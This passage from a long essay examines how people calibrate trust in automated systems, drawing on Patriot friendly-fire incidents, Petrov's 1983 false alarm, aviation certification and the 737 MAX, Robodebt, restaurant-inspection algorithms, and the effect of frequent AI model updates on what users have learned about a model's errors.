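Patriot's mistakes look very rare as a share of friendly flights but quite common as a share of its engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 9 engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 flights. Those two were 18% of its eleven engagements, which is closer to what a crew needs to know when deciding whether to fire. The share of missile tracks that were false may have been higher still, since crews may have held their fire on other false tracks.

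The same figures show that counting one piece of evidence twice can be dangerous. Suppose a missile is 1,000 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to produce a missile symbol. Starting from odds of 1 to 4,000, one symbol raises the odds of a missile to 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. A matching report from a second, independent battery would raise the odds to 250 to 1. But if the same interference caused both reports, the second adds nothing and the chance is still 20%. The crews in the F/A-18 case became more confident as reports came in, but they had no quick way to tell whether the reports were independent.

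### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that watched for American missile launches. His job was to report any attack to his superiors. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls a siren and the word "launch" on a red screen, followed by warnings of four more launches. The system rated the warning's reliability as "highest". He told his commanders that it was a false alarm.

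He gave several reasons over the years. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and Soviet ground radar had found none. He also spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut". TIME quotes him as saying he put the chances of a real attack at 50-50 but didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war.

If Petrov really thought the odds were even, he wasn't certain that the machine was wrong, and the decision depended entirely on which mistake would be worse. Reporting a false attack might have started a nuclear war. Failing to report a real one would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond, though ground radar might still have warned them. Petrov's threshold for believing the machine was high because he weighed those consequences, which people often neglect.

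Petrov was right about the alarm. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed. His superiors praised him at first but later reprimanded him over his paperwork. Petrov thought the faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. In a press article held by the National Security Archive, he said he was certain nobody would have said a word against him for reporting a strike. Other officers could have learned from this that passing on what the machine showed was safer for their careers.

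Petrov's good decision is still weak evidence that officers can tell when a warning system is wrong. A coin toss would have been right half the time, and we praise his intuition only because he was right. His accounts date from years later and differ in emphasis, and Russia Matters reports that he said foreigners exaggerated his heroism. His decision does show the value of evidence from outside the machine. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had less such evidence and less time to use it.

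These cases don't support a general rule about trusting machines more or less. A captain who believed Aegis over his crew might have spared Flight 655, but Patriot's operators trusted their system in that way and killed the Tornado's crew. An officer as sceptical as Petrov might have saved the Tornado, but if it had really been a missile, he could have lost his own crew by waiting.

### What the army learned and forgot

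Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In studies before the army fielded it in 1984, he and his colleagues found that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the army told crews in its early guidance not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews turned automatic mode on because Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for people to control each step of an interception.

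The army came home very pleased with Patriot, despite some warnings. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records a "flurry of Patriot false targets early in the war", and Hawley heard of near misses with friendly aircraft. Patriot's success against missiles was also in doubt. NBC reports that the military and the manufacturer had claimed success rates of up to 80%, but congressional auditors later found it had intercepted no more than 4 of 47 Scuds. An army that relies on such a record may become more confident without being better informed.

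In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automated air defence, but he says it had no effect. The army went on to give crews less training and to use less experienced operators. After the 2003 accidents, a technical specialist on the army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he is describing how others ignored his advice. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the army had trained crews to trust the system.

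The board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing Patriot's software and displays as well as the training. Hawley credits the army with accepting that Patriot could be wrong, adding oversight of decisions to fire, and teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. The Air Force also took over the authority to approve Patriot launches, and still held it when he wrote.

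Hawley was less impressed with training, which was not much longer, and with job rotation, which still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new software, crews kept making mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as planned. A written limit on who may approve a launch survives this turnover, but each new crew has to learn for itself when a classification looks wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

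### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main written policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither sets a minimum time for a decision, a maximum error rate or a required level of automation.

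The United States government deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible, explaining in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. Officers may have days to consider a strike on a building, but nobody can approve every shot against a barrage of missiles. The government has preferred this wording to "meaningful human control", partly because people can exercise judgment when they design or deploy a weapon as well as when it fires.

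The directive requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review. The exemption covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do, where people have the least time to correct the machine.

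A loosely defined requirement can also fail to change practice. Patriot had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience it had little effect, because officials were satisfied if there was a "warm body" at the controls.

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army checked a sample, found the system about 90% accurate, and then let staff adopt its lists after as little as 20 seconds per person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the army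 had a human approver, a measured error rate and a threshold, but the threshold accepted that about one in ten people on the lists was there by mistake. The army could not determine from the sample whether that error rate was acceptable for decisions about whom to kill.

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, propose a more precise division of labour. Machines would list the options, the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Commanders would decide how much each outcome is worth, in advance if necessary, so that a machine could act quickly on their values. In their example, a commander assigns 1,000 points for destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and subtracts 500 for each fighter jet lost. She should then be indifferent between destroying one carrier without losses and destroying two carriers but losing two jets. If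 she isn't, her numbers don't reflect her values and she should change them.

This would force officers to state trade-offs that usually stay unspoken, and Petrov's choice between two terrible mistakes shows why that matters. But DeWees and colleagues also think people should rarely make more than small adjustments to a machine's probabilities. That advice might have helped on the Vincennes, where Aegis had better information than the crew believed, but it would have been bad for Petrov and for the crew that shot down the Tornado, because their machines were wrong about what was in the sky.

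### A little knowledge of AI

Training is supposed to help people recognise such errors, but a little knowledge of AI can make over-reliance worse. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either an AI or a person, and could then change their answers. The researchers also varied how capable they said the adviser was, and measured participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it.

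People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance was greatest among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their ability. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's stated ability also made a difference.

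The participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. General knowledge of AI also differs from years of work with one weapon. Still, the result is worrying for an army that gives its operators a short course and soon reassigns them. The course could teach cautious beginners just enough to trust the machine, and they could leave before they learn its limits.

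### Can simulation replace experience?

In a simulator, a crew could face more false missile tracks in an afternoon than every Patriot crew did in 2003, and learn at once whether each decision was right. After Flight 655, Fogarty similarly suggested that live missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners close to simulated enemies, so that ships would practise holding their fire.

Practice of this kind can teach procedures. A crew can rehearse checking the altitude display before anyone repeats a report, or confirming that a battery is out of automatic mode before readying its launchers. Crews can do both without good intuition, and the checks address mistakes that helped cause real disasters.

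It is harder to teach crews how often to expect a false alarm. A crew learns to fire at every missile symbol if all the symbols in a drill are real, but may learn to hesitate too often if half are false. Radiologists' thresholds shifted in a similar way in the test where half the mammograms showed cancer. A realistic exercise would need thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, and the crew would have nothing to do most of the time. After the 2003 accidents, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep soldiers alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", a problem that an exciting simulation doesn't solve.

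Simulators also contain only the failures someone thought to include. Before 2003, a designer would have had to imagine radar interference producing a false missile, an officer giving an order that meant more than he intended, and a friendly jet flying nearby. Hawley considers extreme situations the hardest to simulate, but they are also when a person most needs to step in.

Even when exercises reveal a fault, an institution may not act on it. The Defense Science Board found that the main system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises before the war. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will or money to fix it.

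Hawley contrasts Patriot units with aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, where crews stay wary of small errors and manage dangerous work very reliably. He attributes this to leadership and culture, but those crews also do much of their real work every day. A flight deck crew lands aircraft many times a week, while a Patriot crew may never fire in combat. Simulation can narrow that gap if crews stay in their jobs long enough to benefit and instructors keep adding failures the crews haven't rehearsed. Crews handled unrehearsed failures worst in the software tests Hawley describes. An army could also use simulations to measure how often each crew fires at a friendly aircraft or lets a missile through.

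## Regulators: does a good record with old systems justify trust in new ones?

A simulator can show within weeks that an air defence crew fires at friendly aircraft too often. But regulators who approve passenger jets worry about failures that may happen once in a billion hours of flight, which is too rare for any test to measure. They have to judge a new aircraft mainly by the record of older ones. Government agencies also use machines for their own decisions, such as which restaurants to inspect or whose benefits to investigate, and must decide how much weight to give staff who disagree with the machine.

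### Why tests can't reach one in a billion

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. If a system's failure could bring the aircraft down, the manufacturer has to show that this will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The target isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), and each aircraft has many critical systems.

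By the rule of three, showing a rate that low takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop, or 900 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nine hours a day. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that even 10,000 copies of the system, running day and night, would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

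Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. Suppose someone with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for at least another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a fault has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in a million of running another billion. Greater confidence requires evidence beyond that record.

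Engineers usually achieve very high reliability through redundancy. If a part and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can measure the individual failure rates in tests and multiply them to get the joint rate. But suppose two separately written programs with these failure rates fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as calculated. Butler and Finelli point out that a 100-year test would probably not reveal even one joint failure.

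John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. One likely reason is that inputs that are hard for one programmer to handle correctly tend to be hard for the others too.

Computers have since become fast enough to run far more simulated tests. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that this helps, but say the limit then becomes how far engineers can trust the simulation and the program that checks the results.

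Regulators have dealt with the problem in different ways. The 1980s guidelines for certifying airliner software stated that nobody could estimate such low error rates with enough confidence, so they asked for good development practice instead of setting a numerical target. British nuclear guidelines barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times a plant needed it, so greater safety required separate protection.

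### The record of earlier aircraft

Airliners are nevertheless about as reliable as the FAA's calculations predict. John Downer, a sociologist who studies technology, tries to explain in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) how calculations that shouldn't work can give the right answer. He argues that regulators don't really depend on them. A new airliner is nearly always a modest change to an old one, and airlines have flown thousands of the old ones for decades. Regulators look at how those aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to do about as well.

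Long service also makes aircraft safer by exposing faults that tests missed. After the loss of two Comet airliners in the 1950s, investigators found that stress built up at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Manufacturers have used rounded windows ever since. Such specific lessons are useful only while designs stay much the same, so manufacturers change designs slowly. Although electronic flight controls and composite materials save fuel, manufacturers didn't put them in airliners until military aircraft had used them for decades.

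Concorde departed from this pattern. It flew more than twice as fast as other airliners, which required new wings, new alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. Even if every flight had been safe, the rule of three would have shown only that the chance of a crash was below about one in 17,000 per flight. One Concorde did crash, in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is too little evidence for such a precise comparison, since it is compatible with a crash rate anywhere from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. But it supports his main point, that regulators could not have known how safe Concorde was when they approved it.

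Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. But if every innovation that succeeds counts as modest in hindsight, regulators can't use his account to judge in advance which changes are small enough to trust.

Littlewood and Strigini show why this matters. Suppose a company's method has met its safety target in all n of its past projects, and we began with no opinion of it. The chance that the next project will also succeed is

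(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes in a row give a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next project will succeed. An 8% chance that an airliner will miss its target is far too high, so the record is good enough only if the new design is barely a new project. The regulator therefore has to judge how similar two designs are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. They ask, for instance, whether, and how closely, an automatic landing system resembles an electronic flight control system.

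Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) argues that aviation's methods transfer to other technologies much less well than people think. His main contrast is with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up a record that could confirm anyone's calculations.

### The record of the people who build them

FAA staff often can't judge a design for themselves. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes how the agency appoints engineers at the manufacturers to check compliance on its behalf. These engineers usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, and the manufacturer pays them. In 1980 there were about three of them for each FAA certification employee, and by 1992 there were eleven. Government auditors estimated in 1993 that these engineers did 90–95% of the regulatory work. In 1989 an internal review found that the FAA had handed over practically all the certification of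 the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its own staff didn't know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the tests.

The FAA judges the engineers more than the aircraft. Downer thinks the agency has little choice, because someone who doesn't work on a design can't acquire the tacit knowledge needed to assess it. Other regulators do the same. One at the British Ministry of Defence said that a single organisation could contain excellent teams alongside "pockets that you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine."

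This is also an unwritten delegation threshold, but it applies to people. It may be a good one, since a regulator has many chances to learn whether an engineer admits mistakes or answers questions fully. But the regulator seldom learns whether an engineer's approval of a critical system was right. A careless engineer who approves a system that will fail once in 10 million hours will probably have a clean record for years, as will a good engineer.

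Defenders of the arrangement argue that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the FAA does. Crashes in the 1970s and 1980s ruined the reputation of the DC-10 and contributed to the decline of its maker, McDonnell Douglas. But manufacturers also need to beat competitors to market, and a missed deadline is a more immediate threat than a crash.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and pilots must now follow its instructions even when an air traffic controller says otherwise. The system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. At high altitude, when two aircraft are about 35 seconds from a possible collision, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

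On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. According to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the Tupolev's copilot objected that TCAS said to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev kept descending, and the Boeing's captain followed TCAS and descended too. The planes collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people.

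| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Safe | Safe |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Collision | Safe |

Each crew was following its own training. In the Tupolev's manual, the controller's instructions came first and TCAS was an additional aid. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on FAA guidance, which put TCAS first. The pilot James Albright (2012) writes that the rules of the United Nations aviation body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), didn't settle which came first. Either rule might have worked if everyone had used it, but TCAS coordinates two aircraft and can't do that if one crew feels free to disregard it.

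The German accident bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) blamed the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, as well as the incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The controller was working two screens alone while a colleague rested. His employer had tolerated this on quiet nights for years, and it must have seemed safe because nothing had gone wrong. That night, his visual collision warning and main telephone line were also off for maintenance.

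When TCAS contradicts a controller, pilots should follow TCAS. The controller's good overall record is little evidence that he is right in these rare cases, just as the Post Office system's general reliability was little evidence that the shortfalls it reported were real. TCAS gives an instruction only when the aircraft are already too close, which usually means that the controller's separation has failed. Pilots can't rely on experience to resolve the conflict, because few ever face one and nobody can reason it through in 35 seconds. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's conclusion that TCAS "provides only one procedure" once it has issued an instruction, which is to follow it.

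ICAO made this explicit in 2003, but it could have done so earlier. In January 2001, 17 months before the crash, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS. The aviation industry prides itself on learning from near misses, but the international rules still hadn't changed when the crash happened.

### The 737 MAX

The rule that pilots should trust the software came too late to prevent the Überlingen collision. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the software acted without alerting the pilots, and regulators approved it based on how Boeing expected pilots to respond.

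The 737 had carried passengers since 1968. In 2017 the FAA approved the MAX as an amended version of the 737, so many unchanged parts didn't have to meet the newest requirements. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down. It acted on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

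The amount of evidence Boeing needed for MCAS depended on what it assumed about pilots. A failure that could destroy an aircraft must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but a failure that the FAA classes as "major" may occur up to once in 100,000. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to notice and correct the problem within seconds. That assumption relaxed the standard by a factor of 10,000. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator without reproducing the sensor fault that could cause the activation. A real fault would also have set off several other alarms.

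On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A sensor had given MCAS a false reading, and the software forced the nose down more than 20 times while the crew struggled with the alarms. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's agreement. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar fault on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong, although they had followed the industry's guidelines.

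Some people had seen the danger. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator in 2012, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the tailplane's electric motor. They didn't record this in the maintenance log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew. Collins would call this relational knowledge, which a line in the log would have passed on.

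After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would now respond to it correctly. The FAA warned pilots about the fault but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, examined the approval. It found that the FAA had received details of MCAS in fragments, through groups that didn't share information with each other, and that the FAA would probably have looked at the system more closely if its engineers had seen a full description of it. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Downer explains why the FAA relied on such employees, but they can protect the public only if they can raise a concern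 and the regulator hears it. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems like MCAS and about what they expect pilots to do.

The MAX also shows how a preference for familiar designs can backfire. Airlines would save money if their 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training, so Boeing had a strong reason to present it as nearly the same aircraft. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification" but can never fully define the difference. The MAX probably was a light modification in most respects, and the safety record of earlier 737s was good evidence about its fuselage, but that record included no flights with MCAS.

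### A record of success, and its condition

Defenders of the informal method can point to its results. According to an article on LSE Blogs, there were 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown. At that rate, there would now be more than 7,000 a year. The people who built, flew and investigated aircraft made this improvement using a great deal of judgment that they never fully wrote down. No formal test produced it, since none could have measured it. After the MAX crashes, the industry again corrected the fault by making MCAS compare both sensors and limiting how often and how strongly it could act.

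The record is strong evidence for the method as long as new aircraft resemble old ones in the ways that affect safety. If they don't, the old flights are evidence about a different machine. The method also requires airlines to fly enough near-identical aircraft to expose rare faults, and investigators to trace those faults before the design changes again. Even then, it relies partly on crashes to reveal faults. That is tolerable, if grim, when a crash kills at most a few hundred people, but it would not be for a machine whose first failure could kill many thousands.

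In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, apparently because someone had failed to fit the bolts that held it. Downer thinks such a simple mistake suggests that Boeing is losing the culture that had made its aircraft safe. One incident can't prove that, but a regulator who trusts a manufacturer because of its people has to keep checking whether they still work there and whether managers still listen to them.

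### Inspectors who ignored the list

Local health departments have a simpler problem than the FAA. They have too few inspectors to visit every restaurant often, so they try to send inspectors where they will find the most violations. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues studied an American department that tried two formulas for choosing restaurants. One averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used data from Yelp. For four two-week periods, inspectors received lists that mixed the formulas' top choices with the inspectors' own, in random order.

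Restaurants the formulas chose had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors chose. The simple average did nearly as well as the complex model. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant from the formulas' list as one they had ranked highly themselves.

Suppose the restaurants chosen by the formula average six violations and those chosen by the inspectors average four. The list has 20 of each, and the inspectors visit 12 of their own choices and 6 of the formula's. They find 12 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 84 violations in 18 visits, or about 4.7 per visit. This is only a third of the improvement the department would have gained over the inspectors' own choices if all 18 visits had followed the formula.

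Inspectors seem to have turned down recommended restaurants that didn't fit their own rules of thumb. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that the inspectors' choices reduced travel, covered more overdue inspections, or favoured serious violations or popular restaurants. Dislike of algorithms doesn't easily explain the choices either, because the department hadn't told inspectors where the recommendations came from.

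This comparison also has a selective labels problem, because violations are counted only at restaurants that inspectors visit. If inspectors skipped the formula's worst suggestions, results from the rest would overstate how good the full list was. Glaeser and colleagues tested for this and found little evidence that it could explain the whole gap. The inspectors' choices may also have had some benefit that the data didn't record, such as following up on a customer's tip.

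They then interviewed staff at 29 departments covering 37 cities. The few departments that had tried algorithms had all gone back to simpler methods, and every department gave inspectors wide freedom to choose. Those that hadn't tried algorithms mostly blamed a lack of data or technical skill, although a simple average of past violations had captured most of the benefit in the pilot. It is harder for a department to decide how much authority its inspectors should keep over the list. In the pilot, the inspectors' judgment prevailed even though it had not proved better.

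### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made the opposite mistake. From 2015 it used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the scheme will calculate a debt of A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$6,500. She owes nothing, but to prove it she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

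Officials defended the scheme partly by saying the department had long used averaging. But staff had previously used it much more sparingly, and could ask an employer for the actual pay records. As with the 737 MAX, officials extended their trust in an old practice to a new system that lacked part of what had made the old one acceptable. The government eventually admitted that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. By then, it had claimed about A$1.76 billion on that basis from some 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million.

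A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. It called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and documented a series of warnings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging annual income in this way would not comply with the law. The proposal that went to ministers still indicated that no new legislation was needed. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, wrote to the head of her department explaining in detail how the scheme produced false debts, but it continued. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials never asked the firm to finalise it.

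Tribunal members also ruled against the method from 2017. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only one person. By not appealing, the department avoided the risk of a public judgment that bound the whole scheme, which would have given it clear feedback and could have stopped the scheme.

Little of this knowledge was tacit. Taylor and the lawyers put their objections in writing, and the student's example takes a few lines of arithmetic. Institutions can ignore what their staff write down, and senior officials had reasons to do so here, since ministers wanted the scheme and the budget already included its savings.

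The restaurant inspectors could override a formula and did so without visible benefit. Taylor's objection was sound, but she had no authority to act on it. In each case, managers could have checked a sample to see whether the disagreement was justified. A health department could send inspectors to 100 randomly chosen restaurants that they had skipped and count the violations. The Australian department could have taken 100 debts and asked the employers what they had paid in each fortnight. It had the legal power to do this, and its staff had done so routinely before Robodebt.

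## Whether judgment can keep pace when the machine changes every few months

Regulators can rely on the record of old airliners because manufacturers change their designs slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months, often without asking the people who use them. A nurse or programmer who takes a year to learn where a model fails may find that it is no longer in use.

### How much one version can prove

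Suppose a clinician handles 20 cases a day with an AI tool and wants to be confident that the tool makes a serious error in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. By the rule of three, she needs to see 3,000 cases in a row without one, which takes 150 working days. If the developer replaces the model every 40 working days, she sees only 800 cases with each version. Even if none of them contains a serious error, she can be confident only that the error rate is below about 4 in 1,000.

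Her experience of earlier versions should count for something. Let r be the share of her old record that still counts after each replacement, so that if r is 50%, every 100 old cases are worth 50 new ones. After many replacements, her effective record on a version's last day is

800 / (1 − r)

| Share that carries over | Record on a version's first day | Record on its last day | Limit on the error rate by the last day |
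|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cases | 800 cases | 0.4% |
| 50% | 800 | 1,600 | 0.2% |
| 73% | 2,200 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 7,200 | 8,000 | 0.04% |

She reaches 3,000 cases only if at least about 73% carry over at each replacement. Even then, she gets there the day before the next replacement, which takes her back to 2,200. To stay above 3,000 all the time, she would need about 79% to carry over.

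Fast replacement does little harm when errors are common. One clinician needs only five days to see the 100 or so clean cases that would show a machine beats a 3% error rate. A whole hospital could also keep learning, since 100 such clinicians would see 3,000 cases in a day and a half, if someone recorded what happened to the patients. Fast replacement harms the individual user who is trying to learn about rare and serious errors from her own cases. How much it harms her depends on r, which nobody can set directly because it depends on how alike the versions are and whether she can tell which of her old lessons still hold.

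### Updates that spoil old lessons

An update that makes a machine more accurate can still lead its user to make worse decisions. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

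Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients with a machine's help. The old version makes 50 errors, all among younger patients, and she catches every one because she checks those patients herself. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all among the elderly patients she has learned not to check, so she misses all 20.

Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game of 150 rounds in which they sorted objects into defective and sound. An AI adviser was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also work out the answer themselves, which always gave the correct result but earned nothing. A player who accepted everything would therefore break even, and could make money only by learning which objects the adviser got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, some players got an adviser that was 85% accurate.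 They earned more if it made no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than players who had kept the old adviser, because they had to learn its faults again.

To see how often updates introduce new errors, Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict deaths in hospital, reoffending and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always more accurate, but its compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. These figures probably overstate the problem for commercial systems, whose first versions are trained on far more than 200 examples. But developers mostly train for accuracy alone, which does not ensure that a new version stays correct on the cases users have come to rely on. When the researchers added a penalty for new errors, they could raise the score considerably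 with little loss of accuracy.

People don't seem to adjust their trust correctly on their own when a system is updated. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a finding that merely telling users about an update can help repair their trust after a failure. The vendor may welcome this, but restored trust helps a hospital only if the new version is reliable enough to justify it.

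Trust can lag behind improvements too, as it seems to have done among the breast radiologists who went on dismissing a tool that its maker had updated many times. Suppose each version is d percentage points more accurate than the last, and before the next one arrives the user closes a share s of the gap between her belief and the truth. Her belief on a version's last day then settles at a distance behind the truth of

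d × (1 − s) / s

If the machine's accuracy rises by 2 points with each version and a user closes half the gap between her estimate and its true accuracy each time, her estimate settles at 4 points too low when a version arrives and 2 points too low when it is replaced. So when improvement is steady, she predictably relies on the machine too little. On any kind of case where a new version is worse, the same slowness makes her rely on it too much. Real users probably learn slowly, as the participants in the experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju did.

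### From one kind of task to another

People who use a general-purpose model also have to apply what they learn from one task to others, since they don't test it on every kind of task first. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments, on questions from 79 standard tests.

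For most random pairs of questions, seeing how one was answered didn't change people's expectations about the other. Where it did, the changes were regular enough for software to predict. Vafa and colleagues used those predictions to work out which questions people would give to various models after seeing a little of their work. Larger models produced better results when mistakes did little harm. But when mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could produce worse results, because people saw a few good answers and became overconfident about the rest.

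Vafa and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example from mathematics. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type, and a right answer gains 1 point while a wrong one loses c points. Users soon see the first model's limits, give it only the arithmetic questions and gain 100 points. They conclude that the second model is good at mathematics in general and give it all 300 questions, for a gain of 200 − 100c. The second model can answer everything the first can, yet its users are worse off whenever a wrong answer loses more than a right one gains.

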